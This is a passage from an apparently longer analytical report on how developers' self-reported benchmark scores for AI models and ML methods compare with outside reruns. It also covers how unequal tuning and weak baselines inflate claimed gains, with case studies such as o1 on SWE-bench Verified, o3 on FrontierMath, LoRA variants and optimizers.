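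Sebastian and colleagues think the changes are partly due to the traits studied. Papers introducing methods typically used the same few traits, such as cancers and blood lipids, while the later papers covered a wider range. A method's rank can vary greatly from trait to trait. C+T came last overall but second for Alzheimer's disease, and LDpred2 came first overall but 13th for platelet count. A different mix of traits could therefore change the rankings in the middle of the table without any favouritism.

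Some of the movement may also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for many methods overlap. Several comparisons often come from the same study, so even those intervals are probably too narrow. But very small differences between methods do not explain the rankings. When the researchers excluded differences of up to 0.01 in accuracy from the combined data, no method moved by more than two places.

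### Evidence from machine learning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied Buchka and colleagues' matched-pair design to machine-learning systems. HunyuanOCR's fall of 17 places in Omer's tally is one hand-picked case.

The nearest equivalent is *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for data in which one category is rare, such as fraudulent payments among millions of honest ones. One technique, SMOTE, adds artificial examples of the rare category by blending pairs of real ones, and researchers have proposed many variants and alternatives. In the 29 papers the review found that reported scores for both a new method and plain SMOTE on the same data, the new method won 1,102 of the 1,395 comparisons that had a winner, or 79.0%.

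In 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method, the researchers ranked their own method best overall, although in 41 of those they acknowledged exceptions. The only study that found no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one that was preregistered. When a method that had ranked first in one study was tested in a later one, it always ranked below the method proposed in the later study.

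Gains are much smaller on neutral tests. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, who ran 85 methods on 104 data sets with four learning programs. The best method beat SMOTE's average AUC by 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the program. Intharah and colleagues also ran nine variants with two stronger learning programs. At fixed settings, none beat SMOTE on either of two measures of how well a program ranks the rare cases above the common ones. After tuning, one variant beat SMOTE on one measure with one program.

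This contrast is weaker evidence than matched pairs would be. The neutral tests used different methods, data and learning programs from many of the original papers. They also compared averages, while the 79.0% figure counts wins of any size. A variant that beat SMOTE by 0.003 on four of five data sets would produce both results without any home advantage.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from benchmarks whose questions several models helped to write. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models use live software tools, compared each model's score on tasks written by its own family of models with its score on the rest. A model had to succeed on all three attempts at a task to get credit for it. On average, models did only 0.5 points better on their own family's tasks, but the differences for individual models were large:

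| Model | Own family's tasks minus the rest, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | +28.2 |
| glm-5.1 | +25.5 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | −18.5 |
| minimax-m3 | −19.0 |

For glm-5.1, the difference affects the ranking. It scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the others, for a total of 50.3. These figures imply that its family wrote only about 15% of the tasks, but those tasks added almost 4 points to its score. That moved it from level with the third-placed model to clearly ahead of it.

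*BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well models write benchmark questions, also found mixed results. Most model families did slightly better on their own questions, but Claude and Qwen3 did worse, and Grok showed almost no difference. As with *SemVerBench*, the gaps in both studies also depend on how hard each family's questions were.

### Whether away results are too low

Outsiders' inexperience with a system might explain part of the gap between its results on its developers' tests and on other people's, as Nießl and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment. For example, PINSPlus's developers might have rescaled the other team's data before running their method on it, whereas Nießl and colleagues kept the default settings. They tried a second value for MBCdeg's main setting, which did not help, but they did not search widely.

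Papers often report lower scores for other people's methods than those methods can achieve. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) collected results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already recorded for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best result on that data set.

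These figures probably overstate how badly outsiders run other people's methods. Ritzert compares each score with the best one on record, which may be a lucky result or an inflated one from the method's own authors. When many papers test the same method, most will fall short of the best score by chance alone. He did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and some scores may come from incompatible test conditions.

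Outsiders' lack of skill can't explain every drop in score. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) re-examined two methods, DGL and ARL, on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of people expressing emotions. The original tests had included some of the same speakers in the training and test data, and had used test scores to choose which version of each model to report. With separate speakers and separate data for choosing the version, DGL's score fell from 77.48 to 67.3 and ARL's from 76.61 to 65.9. These lower scores came from the methods' official code, and the outsiders' own implementations scored similarly. Recognising emotions in unfamiliar speakers is harder, but closer to what most users would need.

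An outsider can also test for mistakes by first reproducing a score the developer published. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, did this before reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed worse on CAISI's benchmarks than on those DeepSeek had selected.

In the later comparisons of the matched pairs, the same outsiders ran both the newer method and the older one. If they were equally unskilled with both, their mistakes would add noise and pull the newer method's win rate towards 50%. If the newer methods' true win rate were 94.7%, about two-thirds of the later comparisons would have to be no better than a coin toss to lower the observed rate to 64.3%. That seems too many for incompetence to be the whole explanation.

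Outsiders may not treat the two methods equally, however. Researchers introducing a third method usually have most to gain from beating the newest rival, so they may take less care with it than with an older one. Buchka and colleagues counted papers introducing a third method as neutral, along with dedicated benchmark studies. Some of the excess they measured could therefore come from researchers being too hard on a competitor's method rather than too generous to their own.

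Outsiders may also use a method for something it was not designed to do. SFMEB doesn't need the step that puts samples on a common scale, which is an advantage when that step is likely to go wrong. The SFMEB paper's simulations included such cases, but the MBCdeg paper's did not. Conversely, the SFMEB paper simulated some experiments with only one sample in each group, which the MBCdeg paper never claimed its method could handle. This is a weaker explanation for PINSPlus's poor results. The PINSPlus paper had tested the method only on survival, so judging it on other clinical variables may be unfair, but it also did badly on survival.

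Whether an expert's or an outsider's score is more useful depends on who will run the system. Nießl and colleagues argue that a method's performance when non-experts use it may matter more, because most users did not develop the method. A hospital choosing software for its staff should therefore give more weight to the scores competent outsiders got with it. A researcher who wants to know the best a method can do should treat those scores as a minimum.

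## How developers' reported scores compare with outside reruns

When a system does worse on another team's benchmark, both the tasks and the people running the test have usually changed. In a rerun, only the people change, because someone outside the developer tests the same model on the same benchmark and compares the result with the self-reported score. The gap between the two scores reflects how the developer ran the test and which result it published, plus noise and any mistakes by the outsider. The gap doesn't include any advantage built into the tasks, because that raises both scores.

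### What makes a valid pair

The comparison is fair only if the developer and the outside tester used the same model version, benchmark version and test setup (software, prompts, tools and computing budget).

Companies use the same name for several versions of a model, so the versions are easy to confuse. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report on its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) gives results for two saved versions and warns that the version customers use may score slightly differently.

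Evaluators may also run different subsets of the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, in each of which a model has to repair code so that it passes a set of tests. Epoch AI uses only 484 of them because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, according to its guide to running the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Such omissions usually make little difference to scores. Leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch omits would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on one SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

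Corrections to a benchmark can matter much more. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board, although the models' rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer's score on the old version is therefore not comparable with an outsider's score on the new one.

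The test setup is the hardest of the three to match. It makes little difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with the model gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a range that could be due to chance. The setup matters far more when a model has to use tools, because it then needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another benchmark, tau-bench, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between two ways of connecting to its model.

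Reported scores can also differ on multiple-choice tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. The difference came from the testing software.

Technical failures can also make an outside score too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a run of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview in which 21 of 290 problems never finished after at least ten retries, so Epoch marked them wrong. The preview scored 10%, so the failures probably lowered its score by less than a point. A model that gets 85% of its answers right would lose about 6 points at the same failure rate.

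### Two studies with different answers

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own, using the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. It treated its own score as the true value and checked whether the published score differed from it by more than 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance. The last column below gives this threshold for each model.

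| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

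None of the gaps is significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral row doesn't really test self-reporting, because Mistral had published no score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. LeCun described the Llama 4 family's results as fudged, and Llama 4 Maverick has the largest excess, but a gap of 2.8 points could easily be noise.

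These tests were individually weak. If every developer had overstated its score by 5 points, only the gaps for GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have been significant. The seven self-reported scores are more informative when taken together. Six are higher than Epoch's, and the seven exceed Epoch's by 1.1 points on average. If Epoch's errors were independent, the 95% interval for that average would run from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. Developers may well overstate their GPQA scores by a point or two, but an average overstatement of 5 points is unlikely.

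Yet a larger study, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), matched 194 pairs of self-reported and outside scores on 15 benchmarks and found that the self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). Sam Donahue ran the project as a fellow of SPAR, a research programme on AI safety. The excess did not differ significantly between US and Chinese laboratories, although *Close, But How Close?* gives p = 0.29 and Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) gives p = 0.13.

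Both studies can be right, because GPQA Diamond is only one benchmark and is unusually simple to run. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives a GPQA example that fits Epoch's results, in which the model MiMo-V2-Flash has a self-reported score of 83.7% and an outside score of 83.5%. Larger gaps probably come from benchmarks that leave the tester more choices. With 194 pairs, SPAR could also detect an average excess too small to distinguish from noise in any single pair.

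Some of the 5-point difference may reflect different setups, which are not necessarily evidence of overstatement. SPAR checked whether each pair of scores used the same model, benchmark version and testing method. A language model judged whether the methods matched when the documentation was unclear. Donahue's own audit of the project found 27 methodological problems, including arbitrary outlier thresholds and a tendency to select reasoning versions of models.

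The site also contradicts itself about the size of the effect. The methodology page describes MiMo-V2-Flash's 0.2-point gap as typical of the average over-reporting, which can't be true if the average is 5.0. SPAR reports a skew toward large gaps, which could put the average far above the typical gap, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction because the page refers to the mean. The 5.0 appears on two other pages, alongside an interval or a list of findings, so the 0.2 is more likely the mistake. Until Donahue resolves the conflict, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

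Deducting 5 points from every self-reported score would also be a mistake. If SPAR calculated its interval by resampling pairs, the interval's width implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developers' scores would then be accurate or too low, and others would be more than 10 points too high. The average gap still matters for close comparisons. Donahue estimates that the best US models lead the best Chinese ones by 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the measure. Using self-reported scores for one side and outside scores for the other could create or hide most of that lead.

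### How seldom anyone can check

Most published scores can't be compared with another party's score for the same model and benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that records who ran each test and under what settings, and keeps conflicting scores side by side. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

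That party is not always the developer, since part of the collection comes from public leaderboards. Scores reported only by the developer are most common for benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks with tools (15.1%), and much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure is reassuring only about published scores, because the collection leaves out laboratories' unpublished internal tests.

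Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The rate is much lower, 7.2%, among all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, so the 51.9% shouldn't be read as the rate at which repeated tests disagree. Neither figure shows whose score was higher.

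The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If two unbiased testers each measure a model with a standard error of 3 points, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the disagreements, though probably not disagreements in half the groups.

A reader needs to know the test settings to find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 combinations for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic information needed to repeat the test, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Across the whole collection, 93.9% of results lacked the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Some developers may have published these details in places the database missed, but researchers who try to match test setups, as in SPAR,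 will often have to guess the missing settings.

Developers also compare their models with rivals whose scores they haven't checked. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, drawn at random from 64 eligible reports. In eight, the developers had rerun every rival under one setup. In 22, they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included an evaluation by a third party. Two language models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly closely on these items, but no human has checked the results yet.

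Copying rivals' published scores can be fair. If every company reports its own model under the best conditions, the table compares best cases. But one company's best case may involve far more computing than another's, and the table rarely shows this. A rerun puts all the models under the same conditions, but it relies on one company to run its competitors' models well. The developers of Mistral 7B avoided the problem with copying by rerunning all the models they compared with their own, and they also mention an independent human evaluation.

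### One model, scores from 21% to 65%

The test setup can change a model's score considerably, as it did for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company also helped create the benchmark, working with the original SWE-bench team to select the 500 problems and using human annotators to remove faulty ones.

| Tester | Setup | o1's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card | Up to five attempts per problem, averaged | 40.9% |
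| OpenAI, release for developers | Not stated in the announcement | 48.9% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | OpenHands, high reasoning effort | 29.1% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | OpenHands, low reasoning effort | 21.0% |
| Weights & Biases | Its own agent built on o1 | 64.6% |

Even OpenAI's two scores are not directly comparable. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the 48.9% to a version with newer training than the one released in ChatGPT two weeks earlier.

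The scoring rule in the system card also affects the comparison. OpenAI let the model try each problem several times, discarded attempts that didn't change the code, and averaged the success rate of the rest. If no attempt changed the code, the problem counted as a failure. If two of five attempts change nothing and two of the other three succeed, the model scores 67% on the problem, whereas counting every attempt would give 40%. An outsider who counts empty attempts as failures will therefore get a lower score from the same answers.

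Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) did the outside runs for *The Danger of Overthinking*, a study of whether models spend too long reasoning when they should be acting. They ran 19 models in the same scaffold, OpenHands, and were not trying to reproduce OpenAI's figure. The high-effort run cost $1,400 and the low-effort one $400. Making two low-effort attempts at each problem and keeping the one with less overthinking scored 27.3%, close to the high-effort result, for $800.

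In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter cites Cuadron's rerun as evidence that OpenAI gamed the benchmark. He allows that the company's choices could perhaps be justified, but thinks they make comparisons with other systems meaningless. He also suspects that OpenAI selected the 500 problems in the way that most favoured its own models. The rerun is not evidence of this, because Cuadron and colleagues used the same benchmark.

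The highest score in the table weakens the charge. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, built an agent on o1 that solved 64.6% of the problems. The company was promoting its own toolkit, but its result shows that o1 could do much better than the 48.9% OpenAI had reported. Reiter is still right that anyone who compares OpenAI's figure with a rival's score in OpenHands is partly comparing scaffolds.

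Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out how much a model can do. When Epoch upgraded its own SWE-bench setup in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly, so its earlier figures had understated what those models could do.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2% (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Four months later, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% (Gülen, 2025).

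OpenAI disclosed that its figure came from unusual conditions. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in the launch broadcast that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the figure as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing than the public one. Most customers would never see that performance, and they could not tell this from a headline figure of 25%.

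Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, but suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's results may come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The selection can't explain the whole gap. In Epoch's run, o3 scored 10%, so it solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if all 180 problems were among the 290 and included all 29 that o3 solved, it would have scored only 16% on the smaller set.

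Differences in computing might explain more of the gap between reported scores and outside reruns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, in later runs, giving GPT-5 ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) raised its score from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 solved 39% of the problems at least once in four attempts, and 46% in 32 attempts. A developer with a good way of choosing among many attempts could therefore report a score far above that of a single attempt. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company did this with o3.

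A smaller model, o3-mini, shows a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI got over 32% when it told the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. The models' ranking varied less than their scores. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's models took the first three places in Epoch's updated results from 2025.

OpenAI's role in the benchmark makes this ranking harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the statement, after the o3 announcement. OpenAI already had access to many problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent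 math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch asked to disclose OpenAI's involvement before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract required OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details of that involvement. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI staff had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out". Epoch thought this description was consistent with the agreement not to train on the problems, but few readers would have guessed from it that OpenAI had most of the answers.

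Under the contract, Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so a third tester cannot easily check either organisation's figures. OpenAI paid for the benchmark but has not stayed in first place. When Epoch released the corrected version in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts, with 87% and 88%.

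### What a rerun cannot detect

An outside rerun can confirm that a developer reported its score accurately, but not that the model can solve new problems of the same kind. Suppose a model would score 60% on a benchmark it had never seen, but training on the questions raises its score to 80%. The developer and an outside tester would both get 80%, so comparing their results would not reveal the effect of that training. SPAR lists this as a limitation of its study, and it also applies to Epoch's GPQA check.

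A rerun doesn't correct mistakes in a benchmark, since the developer and the outside tester both mark the model against the same faulty answers. It also can't show how many versions a company tried before publishing one result. Reiter says large developers tried multiple versions before publishing one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

Detecting training on the test requires questions that the developer has not seen, and FrontierMath has some. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a test of GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 unseen problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), the opposite of what training on the answers should produce.

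The result gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped GPT-5 Pro, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the unseen problems may have been easier. The result also comes from a later model and a harder set of problems than those in the o3 announcement, so it doesn't show whether access contributed to o3's 25.2%.

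## Unequal tuning of the author's system and its rivals

One source of home advantage is that authors work harder on their own system than on its rivals. They know which of its settings matter and try many values for them, but they often run rivals with default settings or with settings that somebody else chose for different data. They are also more likely to look for a bug when their own system scores badly than when a rival does, because they expect the rival to score badly. An outsider who reruns every system with the author's settings may reproduce every score without detecting this unequal effort.

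*Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls this a "familiarity advantage" and gives an example involving optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. Lion's developers found that their optimizer beat AdamW, the standard choice. The developers of another optimizer, Sophia, later found that AdamW did slightly better than Lion overall and that Sophia beat both. But they compared all three only on a smaller model and with a different evaluation, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

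### A lead from extra trials

Suppose systems A and B are equally good. Each system's score depends on its settings, and across all reasonable settings the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 2. A's developers try many settings at random and report the best result, but they run B only once.

| Trials for A | A's expected best score | Expected lead over B | Chance that A wins |
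|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73.1 | 3.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 76.5 | 6.5 | 99.9% |

When A gets 100 trials and B gets one, A leads by 5 points on average and almost always wins, entirely because of home advantage. Giving B ten trials would reduce the average lead to 1.9 points, but A would still win 91% of the time, because 100 of the 110 trials would be A's and each is equally likely to be the best.

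The 5 points may come from better settings or only from luck on the test items. If the settings improve the system, A's users will get about 75 points, but B's users could get the same after similar tuning. If the difference is only luck, A will score about 70 on new items.

The example probably exaggerates the effect of running a rival once, since developers usually choose sensible defaults. If B's default setting is one standard deviation better than average, A's lead is 3 points. But if each system also has a 30% chance of a bug that lowers its score by 10 points, and A's developers fix only their own bugs, A's lead grows by another 3 points on average.

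In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on GANs, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. They trained seven kinds of GAN on four sets of images, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each kind on each set. They then resampled the results to estimate the best score each kind would reach with fewer trials. Most kinds reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse GAN tuned with many trials could beat a better one tuned with few.

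Some differences between the GANs remained. The researchers scored each GAN by how far its images were from real ones, so lower scores were better. On celebrity faces, the GANs' average scores at their best settings ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, a much wider spread than repeated runs of the same GAN would produce. But WGAN GP, which had the best score on faces, had the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues found no GAN that consistently beat one of the original versions from 2014.

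### Old methods that win after tuning

If authors tuned a rival less carefully than their own system, the rival should improve more when someone else tunes both. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found this pattern in three designs for language models. The LSTM dated from 1997, and the other two, RHN and NAS, were recent designs with better published results. The researchers tuned all three with the same automatic program. The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

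| Design | Earlier published score | Score after tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

All these models have between 24 and 28 million adjustable weights. The older LSTM design moved from last to first, and its lead over RHN was well above the 1-point difference that Melis and colleagues considered reliable. An LSTM with 10 million weights scored 59.6, which also beat the larger RHN.

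Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that RHN had less to gain from further tuning because its developers had already tuned it more. They called this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. The table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the new LSTM also had features that some earlier versions lacked. On a third data set, where models predict characters instead of words, the LSTM and RHN performed about equally well.

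Recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, provide a broader test. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 conference papers proposing neural networks for this task and could reproduce seven. They ran each of the seven networks with its authors' best settings and compared it with simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked. They gave each simple method 35 tuning trials.

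Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On one data set, a network called CMN put the right item among its first five suggestions for 42% of users. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%, but the original paper had not included that baseline.

Comparing new networks mainly with other networks can hide such weaknesses for years. Several later papers used a network called NeuMF as a state-of-the-art rival. On one set of film ratings, NeuMF put the right film in its first five suggestions for 54.9% of users, which clearly beat the simplest methods, but a tuned linear method called SLIM did so for 55.9%. A new network that beat NeuMF could therefore still have been worse than a much older kind of method.

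The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simplest methods by 10% to 20%, and it beat SLIM by up to 5%, depending on the measure. The other six papers had problems besides unequal tuning. For example, one network's success on the film ratings depended on an unusual way of splitting the data. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. Neither study shows how the networks nobody could reproduce would have done.

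### Weak baselines that spread

A weak baseline is a rival that performs worse in a comparison than it should because of poor settings, a faulty implementation or unsuitable conditions. One warning sign is a baseline score below its previously published result, which was common in the papers Ritzert collected. This check doesn't work if the earlier result was also too low, or if everyone copies the same bad number.

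*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced one such number in metric learning, which trains a program to place similar images close together, for example for image search. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some of the low scores for contrastive loss seemed to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in each training batch, so a batch of 32 gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the method themselves.

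Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods on three data sets. They used the same underlying network throughout, tuned each method for 50 rounds, and then trained it ten times with the best settings. For each method, the table shows how often an image and the one placed closest to it belonged to the same category.

| Data set | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 68.1% (contrastive loss) |
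| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

There had been some progress on cars and products, but nothing close to a doubling. Papers had differed in their underlying networks as well as their settings. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its rivals had. Before any metric learning, the newer network already scored 48.7% on birds, compared with 41.1% for the older one, so a good part of the claimed gain probably came from the newer network.

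Weak baselines can also come from outside machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations for moving fluids. The usual claim is that a neural network gives an answer faster than a conventional numerical method. McGreivy and Hakim required a fair comparison to follow two rules:

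- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Use an efficient conventional method for the equation in question.

The rule on accuracy matters because a conventional method can give a rougher answer in less time. Without the rule, someone could find a large speedup just by comparing a program run at low accuracy with the same program run at high accuracy. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

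McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. One network that its authors had described as 24 times faster than the conventional method was ten times slower. Another still won, but its advantage fell from a factor of about 1,000 to 7. McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers to repeat, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They attribute the weak baselines partly to a lack of expertise, because even specialists find it hard to predict which conventional method will be fastest on a particular equation.

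### Language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

These problems persist in research on training language models. Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time on the smaller models until no change helped, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

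Several earlier papers had used the same recipe for AdamW. Changing only its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, made training up to twice as fast on a small model, which could account for an entire claimed doubling. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and on the largest models the advantage fell to 1.1 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces another optimizer, MuonH, and reports a speedup of 20% to 30% on models of that size. MuonH's developers measured this themselves, but they used the baseline setup from Wen and colleagues' study, so they had less room to under-tune AdamW.

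Studies that tune carefully can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports on 2,900 models trained using about 30,000 GPU-hours. It ranks the optimizer Mars above another, Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. They think the main reason is that the other team processed less text in each training step, which suits Mars.

The same problem affects fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. LoRA does this efficiently by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additional matrices. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Researchers used a fixed learning rate in 46 of those papers and varied all three of the most important settings in only one.

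When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine of its variants, the best scores of all ten were within 1% to 2% of each other. The developers of one variant had reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions, and the developers of another had reported a further 40%. The best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten. A variant whose errors change more steeply as its weights move needs smaller steps, or training overshoots. Testing two methods at the same learning rate can therefore determine which one wins.

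Some developers now guard against unequal tuning. *SIMIT* (2026), which introduces a method for improving models that read both images and text, gives every rival the same tuning budget as the new method because published settings transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores for ordinary fine-tuning under several settings, none of which changes the comparison with the new method. These checks make both wins more credible, though the developers still chose which settings to search.

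Poorly tuned baselines don't explain every large gain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to improve on 20 published scientific models. The original researchers had tuned only ten of the 20. To test whether the agents were just finishing the tuning, the study gave an agent the same time and computing power but let it change only the settings. Tuning alone recovered a small part of the gains. On a benchmark of Mars images, the gain was 4.3 from tuning and 46.4 when the agent could also replace the underlying network.

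### When equal budgets are unfair

Using the same settings for every system can be very unfair. In one test in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA and a variant called LoRA+ used the same learning rate on seven image tasks. Plain LoRA averaged about 91% and LoRA+ about 11%. LoRA+ uses different learning rates for its two matrices, so the shared value probably didn't suit it. For this reason, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns against applying AdamW's settings to a new method. It also warns against leaving AdamW untuned.

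Giving each system the same number of tuning trials is better but still favours systems that need little tuning. If a system has two settings with five reasonable values each, 25 trials cover every combination. A system with six such settings has 15,625 combinations, and 100 trials cover fewer than 1% of them. The same number of trials also takes more computing time for a slower system, and an old method may start with settings that other people have tuned for years.

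Lucic and colleagues accept the advantage for simpler systems because users face the same difficulty. A hospital that can run only ten trials should prefer the system that does best after ten, even if another would win after 1,000. A researcher asking which idea has more potential needs results from the larger number of trials. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting how the best score changes with the number of trials, which helps both the hospital and the researcher. A single table of best scores would hide any change in ranking as the number of trials grows. Anyone writing an equal-effort rule for a safety evaluation also has to decide what to equalise.

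### Training towards the test

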